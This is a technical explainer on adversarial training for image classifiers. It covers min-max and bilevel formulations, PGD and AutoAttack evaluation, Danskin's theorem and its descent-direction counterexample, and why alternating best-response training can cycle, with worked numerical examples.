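# Decoupling Attacks and Defenses in Adversarial Training: What It Does and Does Not Achieve

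## What problems do the attacker and the defender solve in adversarial training?

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. The developer alters the training inputs so that the current model gets them wrong, trains the model on the altered inputs, and repeats. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are networks that take a picture and return a score for each of a fixed list of classes. The altered pictures, called adversarial examples, look like the originals to a person, but the network puts them in the wrong class.

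The alteration, or perturbation, written δ, has to be small, because a large one could replace the cat in a picture with a dog. Researchers therefore set a budget ε and allow only perturbations of size at most ε, where size usually means the largest change to any single pixel value. The field's standard test is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and the usual budget there is ε = 8/255. This lets each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, change by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, lists a normally trained network that classifies 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly, but 0.0% of those attacked within this budget.

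### The min-max problem

The attacker and the defender both ultimately care about the classification error, or 0-1 loss, which is 1 if the predicted class is wrong and 0 if it is right. Gradient-based training cannot use this loss directly, because a tiny change in the model's parameters usually changes no predictions and the gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. Developers instead optimize a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the error. The most common is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right class.

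*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) explains why minimizing a surrogate loss works in ordinary training. The surrogate is an upper bound on the classification error, so lowering it limits how large the error can be. For example, a model that misclassifies an image gives the right class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy, with logarithms to base 2, is at least 1. An attacker wants to increase the error, and raising an upper bound does not guarantee that the error rises. The case for giving the attacker and the defender different objectives starts from this asymmetry.

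Nearly all later work builds on the formulation that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, x an image, y its correct label, and L the surrogate loss, and the expectation averages over the data. The attacker solves the maximization inside the brackets, finding the allowed perturbation that makes the loss largest for a given θ. The defender solves the minimization outside, choosing θ to keep the average loss low under these perturbations. The game is zero-sum because the defender minimizes the same quantity that the attacker maximizes. During training, the developer's own code plays both parts.

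The formula is appealing because a small worst-case loss on an image guarantees that every perturbation within the budget is harmless, including those that no existing attack would find. However, the defender's objective is itself the answer to an optimization problem, so evaluating even one candidate θ requires solving the attacker's problem for that θ. An optimization with this structure is called a nested problem.

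### One step of training

For a deep network no formula gives the worst perturbation, so the attacker has to search. The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats the update

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta,\,x+\delta^{(k)},\,y)\big)\Big)$$

For each pixel value, the attacker uses the gradient to determine whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, then moves the value by a step α in that direction. The projection Π then cuts back any change that exceeds ε and keeps the result a valid image. The method is called descent, although it increases the loss, because it descends on the negative of the loss. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε.

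Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, describe a current recipe for CIFAR-10, with ten PGD steps of size 2/255 inside a budget of 8/255. One training step then goes like this:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and hold θ fixed. For each image, start from a small random perturbation and run the ten PGD steps.
2. Freeze the perturbations. From here on the altered images count as ordinary data, and no gradient flows back through the search that produced them.
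3. Compute the loss on the altered images, take its gradient with respect to θ, and move θ one small step downhill.
4. Throw the perturbations away. The next batch faces a slightly different model, so the search begins again.

Ten of the eleven forward-and-backward passes in this loop go into the attack, which helps explain why people want to couple the two problems less tightly. Huang and colleagues keep the same alternation between attack and update as in 2017, but they also replace plain cross-entropy with TRADES, a loss that balances accuracy on clean images against accuracy on attacked ones, and add up to 50 million synthetic images to the training set.

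The second step holds the perturbations fixed while updating θ, even though changing θ also changes the worst attack. Danskin's theorem, a classical result about the gradient of a maximum, justifies this when the attack is an exact maximizer and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds for real networks, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in their experiments.

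They also tested how well PGD searches by restarting it from 100,000 random points for individual images, and found many distinct local maxima with nearly the same loss. This is good evidence that PGD rarely misses a much higher loss that another gradient-based search would have found. It is weaker evidence about attacks that don't use gradients.

### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after an attack. It depends on the attack and on ε. An attack may miss a perturbation that would fool the model, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value for that ε.

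Stronger searches lower the measured accuracy. One way to strengthen the search is to restart PGD from several random points and keep the most damaging result. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues' network scored 93.2% against 40 PGD steps from a single start, 90.4% with 20 restarts, and 89.3% with 20 restarts of 100 steps each. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven PGD steps, and 45.8% against twenty.

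Most researchers now compare defenses using AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) assembled in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* from four attacks that require no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one maximizing cross-entropy and the other a loss built from differences between class scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

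*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) recounts AutoAttack's original test on 49 deterministic defenses. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for all but one defense, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and by more than 30 for eight. Measured robustness still depends a good deal on the choice of attack. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained with a fast one-step attack scores 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Even AutoAttack misses some harmful perturbations. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) let two of its component attacks run far past their default limits and found that the search had been stopping too early on many images.

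As of April 2026, the best robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at ε = 8/255 was 73.71%, with 93.68% on clean images. It belongs to a very large network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. Two later models, only the first of them on that leaderboard, look better at first sight:

| Model | AutoAttack | Attack adapted to the defense |
|---|---|---|
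| Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | – |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Noise and filtering plus adversarial training | 74.32% | 73.00% |

MeanSparse is an operator that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses only AutoAttack and ranks the MeanSparse model as the most robust of 98. RobustBench ranks it second because an attack that works around the operator lowers its accuracy further. The last row comes from *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026), which adds random noise to each image and then smooths it. Its lead disappears under a version of AutoAttack that accounts for the randomness. So 73.71% is the figure to beat. The leaderboard's entry for the 2017 method is 44.04%.

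### Writing the attacker's answer into the defender's problem

The min-max formula hides the attacker's answer inside the word "max". It is often more useful to give that answer a name. Let δ*(θ), the attacker's response, be a perturbation that solves the inner problem for the model θ. (Each image has its own, and the notation leaves that out.) The problem becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,\,x+\delta^*(\theta),\,y)\big] \quad\text{where}\quad \delta^*(\theta)\in\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

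The attacker and the defender solve a bilevel problem, in which one optimization is nested inside another. The general form allows the two optimizations to have different objectives. According to *Perturbed Gradient Descent via Convex Quadratic Approximation for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization* (2025), it reduces to ordinary adversarial training when the attacker's objective is exactly the negative of the defender's loss.

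Under that condition the rewriting changes nothing but the notation. Plugging a maximizer into a function returns the function's maximum, so for every θ the defender sees the same number in both versions, and the same θ comes out best. Suppose, to take a made-up case, that there were only two models to choose from and three allowed perturbations, with these losses:

| | δ₁ | δ₂ | δ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
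| Model A | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Model B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

In the min-max version, the worst-case losses are 0.8 for A and 1.5 for B, so the defender picks A. In the bilevel version, the attacker's responses are δ*(A) = δ₂ and δ*(B) = δ₃, which give the same losses, so the defender again picks A. Both versions require searching along both rows.

A perturbation δ*(θ) that is the worst case for one set of parameters θ can be nearly harmless for another. Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network with perturbations computed on the network itself and on other networks. The network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% when seven PGD steps were computed on the network itself, to 64.2% when the same attack was computed on an independently trained copy, and only to 86.0% when it was computed on a copy trained without adversarial examples.

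### Four things called decoupling

"Decoupling" the attack from the defense can mean at least four things, and a method can do one without the others. They are easiest to tell apart by which perturbation goes into the defender's loss when the model's parameters are θ.

- Writing the two roles separately. Robey and colleagues put the zero-sum game into bilevel form and describe the roles of attacker and defender as "now decoupled". The perturbation is still δ*(θ). Their notation makes this easy to miss, because they write the optimal attack without a θ, though θ appears inside the attacker's problem.
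- Giving the two roles different objectives. This is the step that Robey and colleagues go on to take. Their defender minimizes a surrogate such as cross-entropy, while their attacker maximizes the negative margin, the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one. The game is then no longer zero-sum. The perturbation solves a different problem, but still one posed about the current θ.
- Solving the two problems in turn, or at different times. The standard loop already does a little of this, since it attacks first and updates afterwards. A looser schedule would keep the same perturbations through several updates, so that the defender trains at θ on a response to some earlier model.
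- Making the attack independent of θ. The perturbation comes from somewhere that never consults the model, and it stays the same whatever the defender does.

Getting attacks from an outside source does not by itself make the attack independent of the defense. In *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization*, Qiu, Khanduri and Liu (2026) study a defender who receives perturbations from a black box and cannot see the attacker's objective, gradients or search procedure. The black box still responds to the current model, so the defender must query it again whenever θ changes. Their method queries it more often than usual, changing one parameter at a time to estimate how each change affects the perturbations.

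With a fully independent attack, the defender's problem becomes ordinary training on a fixed set of altered images, with no attack problem nested inside it, but it may no longer be the same problem. Suppose the defender in the table above trained only against δ₂, the worst perturbation for model A. Model B would have a loss of 0.2 and model A a loss of 0.8, so the defender would switch to model B, even though its worst-case loss is 1.5. The central question about decoupling is which of these separations, if any, lets the defender find a robust θ without the attacker's solution for that θ.

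## Why does each update of the defender need the attacker's current answer?

A defender who trains by gradient descent needs only the slope of the worst-case loss at the current θ for each update, rather than a comparison of whole models like the one in the table of models A and B. The slope shows which small change in the parameters will lower the loss. To compute it, the defender needs the attacker's full solution for the current θ, but doesn't need to know how that solution would change if θ moved.

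### The gradient of a maximum

Take one image x with label y, and write ℓ(θ, δ) for the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) on its perturbed version. The worst-case loss is

$$\varphi(\theta) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell(\theta,\delta) = \ell(\theta,\,\delta^*(\theta))$$

The defender minimizes the average of φ over all images. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so we can make the argument for a single image.

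On the right-hand side θ appears twice. Changing the parameters changes the loss on the present perturbation, and it also changes which perturbation is worst. If δ*(θ) moves smoothly, the chain rule gives one term for each effect:

$$\nabla\varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta,\delta^*) + \Big(\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_\delta \ell(\theta,\delta^*)$$

The first term is cheap, because the defender can freeze the attack and differentiate as usual. The second contains the implicit gradient dδ*/dθ, which is expensive for a large network. Fortunately the second term is zero. If the worst perturbation lies strictly inside the budget, the loss is flat there in every direction of δ, so the last factor vanishes. Where a pixel has hit its limit of ε and the loss still slopes outward, a small change in θ leaves the pixel at its limit, so dδ*/dθ vanishes for that pixel. (The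 cancellation generally fails when the attacker maximizes something other than the defender's loss.)

Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, reaches the same conclusion without assuming that δ*(θ) moves smoothly. It has three conditions:

- The set of allowed perturbations is non-empty and compact, which for a pixel budget means closed and bounded. This guarantees that a worst perturbation exists.
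- For every fixed δ, the loss is differentiable in θ.
- The gradient of the loss with respect to θ varies continuously with θ and δ together.

Let Δ*(θ) be the set of all worst perturbations for θ, since there may be several. Then φ has a slope in every direction h, and the slope is

$$\varphi'(\theta;h) = \max_{\delta\in\Delta^*(\theta)} h^\top \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta,\delta)$$

If there is only one worst perturbation, φ is differentiable at θ and its gradient is ∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ ℓ(θ, δ*(θ)). This is why a developer may stop gradients from flowing back through the PGD search.

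The conditions are sometimes hard to meet. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020), the attacker chooses a probability distribution over perturbations instead of a single perturbation. The set of such distributions may not be compact, so proving a similar rule requires extra assumptions.

A small example shows what the theorem does and doesn't guarantee. Let θ and δ be numbers between −1 and 1, and let the loss be θδ − δ²/2. The attacker's best response is δ* = θ, so the worst-case loss is θ²/2, with slope θ. Suppose the attack is then frozen at δ = 0.5, the best response to θ = 0.5. The loss becomes 0.5θ − 0.125, which has slope 0.5 for every θ. This matches the slope of the worst-case loss at θ = 0.5, but the worst-case slope is 0.3 at θ = 0.3 and 0 at θ = 0. The frozen attack gives the right gradient for the model it was computed on, but the defender's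 next update changes the model.

### What an old attack does to training

A stale gradient of 0.5 still points the right way when the true gradient is 0.3. But with a simpler loss, ℓ = θδ, where δ is again between −1 and 1, an old attack can give a gradient that points the wrong way. The attacker's best response is δ = 1 when θ is positive and δ = −1 when θ is negative, so the worst-case loss is φ(θ) = |θ| and the most robust model is θ = 0.

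Suppose two defenders start at θ = 0.5 with a step size of 0.2. One computes the attack once, gets δ = 1, and uses it for every update. The other recomputes the attack before each update.

| Updates made | θ, old attack | Loss on old attack | Worst-case loss | θ, fresh attack | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
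| 3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

The first defender's training loss falls at every update, yet after five updates the model is exactly as vulnerable as at the start, and no one could tell this from the training record. The loss on any fixed δ is at most the worst-case loss, so the first defender is reducing a lower bound while the worst-case loss itself goes back up. The second defender hovers around zero and would settle closer to it with smaller steps.

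The old attack remained the worst one as long as θ was positive, so recomputing it until then was unnecessary. But the defender can't tell when the worst attack has changed without searching for a better one, which means returning to the attacker's problem.

### Ties between attacks

In the same game at θ = 0, the loss is 0 whatever the attacker does, so every δ from −1 to 1 is a worst perturbation. A defender given δ = 1 would compute a gradient of 1 and step to θ = −η, where η is the step size. The worst-case loss would rise from 0 to η, so a smaller step would reduce the rise but not prevent it.

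This contradicts a corollary that Mądry and colleagues drew from Danskin's theorem. Under the corollary, the gradient at any worst perturbation, if nonzero, gives the defender a descent direction, meaning a direction in which a small enough step lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that the corollary is false and that such a step can raise the loss at any learning rate. Cevher, a co-author, teaches the counterexample with the same function, θδ, in the lecture course *Mathematics of Data* (2023).

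The slopes in Danskin's theorem are one-sided, so a function with a positive slope in one direction need not fall in the opposite direction. For example, |θ| rises from zero both to the left and to the right. Mądry and colleagues computed the slope of φ in the direction of the gradient, found that it was positive, and mistakenly concluded that φ must fall in the opposite direction, which would follow if φ were differentiable.

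In the example above, θ = 0 is already the best model, so no step could have lowered the loss. Adding a second parameter makes improvement possible. Let the loss be 2θ₁δ + θ₂, so that the worst-case loss is 2|θ₁| + θ₂, and start at θ₁ = θ₂ = 0. Every δ is again a worst perturbation. The gradient at δ = 1 is (2, 1), and a step of size 0.1 against it leads to (−0.2, −0.1), where the worst-case loss is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Lowering θ₂ alone by 0.1 would have brought the worst-case loss down to −0.1. The defender saw only one of the tied attacks, so the step mostly changed θ₁, which raised the loss under the opposite attack, δ = −1.

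The trouble arises because the attacker and defender have opposite objectives. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) treats a case where the inner problem is also a minimization, so both levels reduce the loss. The slope of the combined objective is then the smallest of the slopes at the tied solutions, so it cannot exceed the slope at any one of them. One solution with a non-zero gradient is therefore enough to guarantee descent.

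Training will almost never land exactly on a harmful tie. Under Danskin's conditions, φ is differentiable at almost every θ, and wherever it is differentiable, all the worst perturbations give the same gradient, so the defender can use any of them. Near-ties can still cause harm. In the two-parameter example, suppose θ₁ starts at 0.01 instead of 0. Then δ = 1 is the only worst perturbation and its gradient is the true gradient of φ, but the same step of size 0.1 moves θ₁ past zero and raises the worst-case loss from 0.02 to 0.28. Only a step size below about 0.013 would have lowered the loss.

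Trained networks do seem to have many near-ties. Mądry and colleagues found many local maxima with nearly equal loss, about as far apart as random points within the budget and at angles near 90°. In a talk presenting the work of Robey and colleagues, Cevher showed the same pattern. Perturbations from different starting points stay well apart, while their losses cluster around a value far above the loss on the clean image.

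### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre and colleagues propose to use several attacks in each update. Their method, Danskin's Descent Direction or DDi, works as follows:

1. Run the attack M times from different starting points, and compute the gradient with respect to θ for each result. Call these gradients g₁ to g_M.
2. Among all weighted averages of them, with non-negative weights that sum to one, find the shortest vector g.
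3. Rescale g to length one and move θ a step against it.

The inner product of the shortest average g with each g_m is at least the squared length of g, so a small step against g lowers the loss on all M attacks. In the two-parameter example, the gradients at δ = 1 and δ = −1 are (2, 1) and (−2, 1), and their shortest average is (0, 1), which is the better step found above. In the game with loss θδ, the gradients at θ = 0 are 1 and −1, which average to zero, so the defender correctly stays at θ = 0.

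Using Danskin's theorem correctly therefore makes the defender more dependent on the attacker, because each update requires M attacks on the current model rather than the one attack the standard loop requires.

In tests on CIFAR-10, DDi raised robustness faster than ordinary PGD training in the early stages, and it was more stable. But Latorre and colleagues used networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalization. Most image classifiers use both ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero, and batch normalization (BatchNorm), which rescales a network's internal features using the statistics of the current batch. ReLU has a kink at zero, which violates the theorem's second condition. BatchNorm makes the loss on one image depend on the other images in the batch, so the attacker's problem can no longer be solved separately for each image. Latorre and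 colleagues acknowledge that PGD training still does better on networks with both components, and that current theory can't explain why. Cevher tells students that in practice the lack of descent "does not seem to matter".

A later test on text gives another reason for caution. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) used DDi to train a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The classifier's accuracy was 61.07% under PWWS, an attack that swaps words for synonyms. But its average confidence was 99.91% even on attacked reviews, and such extreme confidence leaves an attack little signal to guide its search. When the researchers lowered the confidence by dividing the classifier's scores by a constant, searched for attacks on this modified version, and tried them on the original, accuracy fell to 23.08%.

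They traced the overconfidence to the third step of DDi, which rescales every gradient to length one. A classifier trained on unattacked reviews with the same rescaling also seemed robust, at 53.03%, but dropped to 21.36% after the correction. DDi therefore added less than two percentage points of real robustness in this comparison. The experiment used text, but the rescaling is part of the general method, so the early lead on CIFAR-10 would need a similar check before it could be attributed to better descent directions.

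### When the attacker stops too early

So far we have assumed that the attacker finds an exact worst perturbation. But in practice PGD runs for a fixed number of steps and returns whatever perturbation it has reached. Liang and colleagues warn that the resulting gradient can mislead the defender if this perturbation is far from the worst one. They give an example where a suboptimal perturbation yields a direction of zero.

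The game with loss θδ behaves the same way. At θ = 0.5, the worst perturbation is δ = 1 and the true gradient is 1. If the attacker stops at δ = 0.6, the defender gets a gradient of 0.6, which has the right sign but is too small. If the attacker stops at δ = 0, the gradient is zero and θ doesn't change, although the worst-case loss is still 0.5. If the attacker stops at δ = −0.2, the defender raises θ, which increases the worst-case loss.

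How good does the attack have to be? There is a clean answer when the loss has a single peak in δ and curves downward around it at a rate of at least μ. Let γ be the gap between the worst-case loss and the loss at the perturbation δ̂ that the attacker found, and let K bound how fast the defender's gradient changes with δ. Then

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta,\hat\delta) - \nabla\varphi(\theta)\big\| \;\le\; K\sqrt{2\gamma/\mu}$$

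For the earlier loss θδ − δ²/2, both K and μ are 1. If the attacker stops at δ = 0.4 when the best response is 0.5, the gap in loss is only 0.005, but the gradient is off by 0.1, a fifth of its correct value. Because the gradient error here scales with the square root of the gap, the attacker has to close three quarters of the gap to halve the error.

The loss of a deep network has many peaks, so even this guarantee no longer holds. In the earlier near-tie, with θ₁ = 0.01, the perturbation δ = −1 has a loss only 0.04 below the worst, yet its gradient is (−2, 1), while the gradient of the worst-case loss is (2, 1). This limits what one can infer from the restarts that Mądry and colleagues ran. Even if PGD gets close to the highest loss, the gradient at the perturbation it finds need not be close to the gradient of the worst-case loss.

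In its film-review experiments, *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* varied both the number of attacks in DDi and the length of each search. With three attacks per update, increasing the search from three PGD steps to seven raised accuracy under the corrected attack from 23.08% to 31.21%. Increasing the number of attacks from three to five, with the search length held at five or seven steps, brought no improvement. In that setting, solving the attacker's problem better helped more than collecting more answers to it. This evidence is suggestive at best, though, because the spread between runs was several points in some cases.

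### Why training works anyway

As with ties, a training step of ordinary length can cross a kink in ReLU without landing on it. Mądry and colleagues argued that the kinks do little harm because the points where the gradient jumps form a set of measure zero, so training should practically never hit one. That argument is reasonable for landing on a kink, but it doesn't cover steps that cross one.

Their argument about inexact attacks starts from the fact that PGD usually ends at a local maximum, the perturbation with the highest loss within some smaller region S′ of the allowed perturbations. If the attacker had to stay inside S′, this perturbation would be an exact solution, and the theorem would apply. The update therefore makes progress against an attacker confined to S′ and lowers the loss on the perturbation that PGD found. If that perturbation fools the network, the defender has repaired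 a real weakness. The argument is sound when the local maximum is the only one in S′. But the same update can still raise the loss elsewhere in the budget, as it did in the two-parameter example.

We then need experiments to tell whether the repairs accumulate. The loss on attacked training images falls steadily, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the loss that PGD finds may be lower than the worst-case loss. Training against a weak attack can look just as successful. A network that Mądry and colleagues trained on a one-step attack classified 95.1% of images correctly under that attack but 0.0% under seven PGD steps. Attacks not used in training are a better test, and PGD training also does well against those. For instance, the 2017 method's leaderboard score comes from AutoAttack, which did not exist when the network was trained.

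*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) similarly acknowledges that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply to an inexact attack, but reports that training still gives good robustness, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

Random starting points probably help. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times within a batch, because each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up. Over many passes through the data, the defender therefore trains on many of the nearly tied attacks one at a time, whereas DDi would collect them within a single update.

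There is also a partial theoretical reason why an occasional step in the wrong direction need not ruin training. When the loss is convex in θ for every fixed δ, the version of Danskin's theorem in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) implies that the gradient at any single worst perturbation is a subgradient of φ, the slope of a plane that touches φ at θ and lies on or below it everywhere else. A step against a subgradient can raise the worst-case loss, but a short enough step still brings θ closer to the minimizer, which is why subgradient methods with suitably shrinking steps converge. The loss of a deep network is not convex in θ, so for deep networks this is only an analogy.

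*Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, by Mianjy and Arora, proves convergence results for much simpler networks, those with two layers. The attacker maximizes a lower bound on the classification error, obtained by reflecting the usual surrogate loss about the origin. This change guarantees that the PGD attack converges. If a linear boundary can separate the classes, the paper also bounds the number of iterations that the whole training procedure needs, for any network width and initial parameters. The procedure still runs the PGD attack as an inner loop.

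## Can the two sides solve their problems in turn instead of nesting them?

A defender could avoid the nesting by dividing training into rounds, each with two separate optimization problems solved in turn. First, the attacker finds the worst perturbation of every training image for the previous round's model. The defender then trains on the altered images as an ordinary dataset until no other θ would do better. Game theorists call this alternating best response.

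Standard adversarial training also alternates between attacker and defender, but the defender takes only one small gradient step before the attacker searches again. If the defender instead trains to convergence each turn, the model moves much further from the one the attacks were designed against, and the two sides can keep reacting to each other without ever settling.

This happens with models A and B from the earlier table. A defender who trains only on δ₂, the worst perturbation for A, switches to B. The worst perturbation for B is δ₃, on which B has a loss of 1.5 and A only 0.4, so the defender switches back. The defender therefore ends every second round with B, although A is more robust. The game with loss θδ also cycles if θ has to stay between −1 and 1. The defender responds to δ = 1 with θ = −1, the attacker switches to δ = −1, and the defender moves to θ = 1, without ever choosing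 the robust model, θ = 0.

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proved that linear classifiers can behave the same way, even in a game that has a robust solution.

### The worst attack on a linear model

A linear classifier multiplies each input feature x_i by a weight w_i, sums the results, and predicts the label, y = 1 or y = −1, from the sign of the total, wᵀx. Balcan and colleagues use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y wᵀx), which is zero once the total has the right sign and a size of at least 1. They add a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to discourage large weights.

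A perturbation δ changes y wᵀx by the sum of the terms y w_i δ_i, and the attacker wants this sum to be as negative as possible. Each δ_i can take any value from −ε to ε regardless of the others, so the attacker can choose them one at a time. The best choice pushes every feature by the full budget, in the direction that hurts given the sign of its weight:

$$\delta = -y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$$

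The formula does not contain x, so the attack shifts all examples of a class by the same amount. Each feature lowers y wᵀx by ε|w_i|, and the defender's nested problem becomes

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\Big(0,\;1 - y\,w^\top x + \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|\Big)\Big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2$$

The defender no longer needs to search for an attack, but the attacker's response remains in the problem as the penalty ε∑|w_i|, which changes with w. Because the penalty is inside the hinge, it adds no loss on examples that the classifier gets right by a wide enough margin even under attack. Balcan and colleagues call minimizing this objective optimal adversarial training. Deep networks have no comparable formula, only bounds.

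### A weight that never settles

In the game that Balcan and colleagues study, feature i has mean μ_i in class 1 and −μ_i in class −1, and the features are independent given the label. They call a feature robust if |μ_i| is larger than ε and non-robust otherwise. The attacker can move the two class means of a non-robust feature until they meet, or even swap sides.

This example has a single non-robust feature with mean 0.1 and a budget of ε = 0.3. To keep the arithmetic simple, x equals exactly 0.1 in class 1 and −0.1 in class −1, and λ = 0.01. The defender starts by training on clean data. The losses below leave out the small penalty on w².

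| Round | Mean of class 1 after the attack | Weight after training | Loss on that attack | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean data) | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | −0.2 | −5 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −5 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

While the weight is positive, the attacker subtracts 0.3 from class 1 and moves its mean to −0.2. The feature now predicts the label with the opposite sign, so the defender makes the weight negative. The attacker then adds 0.3 instead, which moves the mean to 0.4, and the defender makes the weight positive again. The defender ends every round with a perfect score on the attacks it trained on.

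Minimizing the nested loss gives a different answer. The loss is 1 − 0.1w + 0.3|w|, which equals 1 + 0.2w for positive weights and 1 + 0.4|w| for negative ones. Its minimum is at w = 0, where the worst-case loss is 1, lower than in any round of the table. The defender does best to ignore this feature and rely on other features.

A robust feature does not cause this problem. If the mean were 0.5, the attack would move it to 0.2, which has the same sign. The defender would choose w = 5, the attacker would respond with the same attack, and the process would stop after one round at the weight that also minimizes the nested loss.

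### What Balcan and colleagues proved

Their first theorem applies to every non-robust feature in the game. If the feature's weight is positive after one round, it is zero or negative after the next, and if it is negative, it is zero or positive after the next. The proof follows the example above. The attack moves the feature's mean to zero or past it, and the best hinge-loss weight never has the opposite sign to the mean.

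A weight that reaches zero may not stay there. The sign of zero is zero, so under the formula the attacker does not change that feature. The defender then sees the feature's original mean and has reason to use it again. In the one-feature example, the weight would return to 10.

Changes of sign do not by themselves rule out convergence, since the weights could shrink towards zero as they flip. To exclude this, Balcan and colleagues consider data with one robust feature, which matches the label with probability p, and many weak features whose means are positive but less than half of ε. Let m be the square root of the sum of the weak features' squared means, and let σ, which is at least 1, bound their standard deviations. If

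$$p < 1 - \frac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{\sigma}{m} + \frac{\lambda}{2m^2}\Big) - \frac{\sigma}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\lambda}}$$

then the defender puts at least a fixed share of the squared weight on the weak features in every round. The total weight cannot shrink to nothing either, so the classifier never converges.

Adding weak features increases m and makes the middle term negligible, but the last term still requires a large λ. With p = 0.7 and σ = 1, λ must exceed about 5.6. Balcan and colleagues use λ = 0.01 in their synthetic experiment, which is too small to meet this condition or the tighter one in their appendix. The non-convergence theorem therefore does not cover that experiment, although the theorem about signs does.

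The same game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices in which neither player could do better by changing its own choice alone. In this equilibrium, the attacker shifts each robust feature by the full ε towards the other class, but shifts each non-robust feature only by its own mean, so that its mean becomes zero in both classes. The non-robust features then carry no information about the label, so the defender gives them zero weight. With zero weight on these features, the attacker can't gain by shifting them differently. Balcan and colleagues show that every equilibrium of the game has the same classifier, with zero weight on all non-robust features. Minimizing the nested objective also gives these features zero weight.

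This equilibrium attack depends on the means and on ε, but not on w. A developer who knew the means could compute the attack once, train normally on the shifted data, and get the robust classifier. In the example, the developer would subtract 0.1 rather than 0.3 from class 1. So a fully independent attack can work, at least in a linear game with known, independent features. But a deep network learns its own features, so a developer can't compute their means from the data before training.

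### The experiments

For the synthetic test, Balcan and colleagues used 2,000 features, with p = 0.7 for the robust one. The weak features had mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.01, and the budget was 0.02. After training in turns, the classifier got 100% of clean test examples right and 0% of attacked ones. Training with the nested objective gave 70% accuracy on both, which is what the robust feature alone can achieve.

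The 100% and 0% figures are compatible. A classifier that added up 2,000 weak features would get a total of about 20 in class 1, with a standard deviation of only 0.45. The attack subtracts 0.02 from each feature, which lowers the total by 40, to about −20.

A second experiment trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, with five gradient steps on each set of attacks. At ε = 64/255, the nested objective reached about 80% robust accuracy by the tenth round, compared with 20% for turn-taking. At ε = 96/255 the figures were around 50% and 0%, and at 128/255 both methods scored 0%. The change in the weights from round to round stayed around 0.3 for turn-taking, almost three times as much as for the nested objective.

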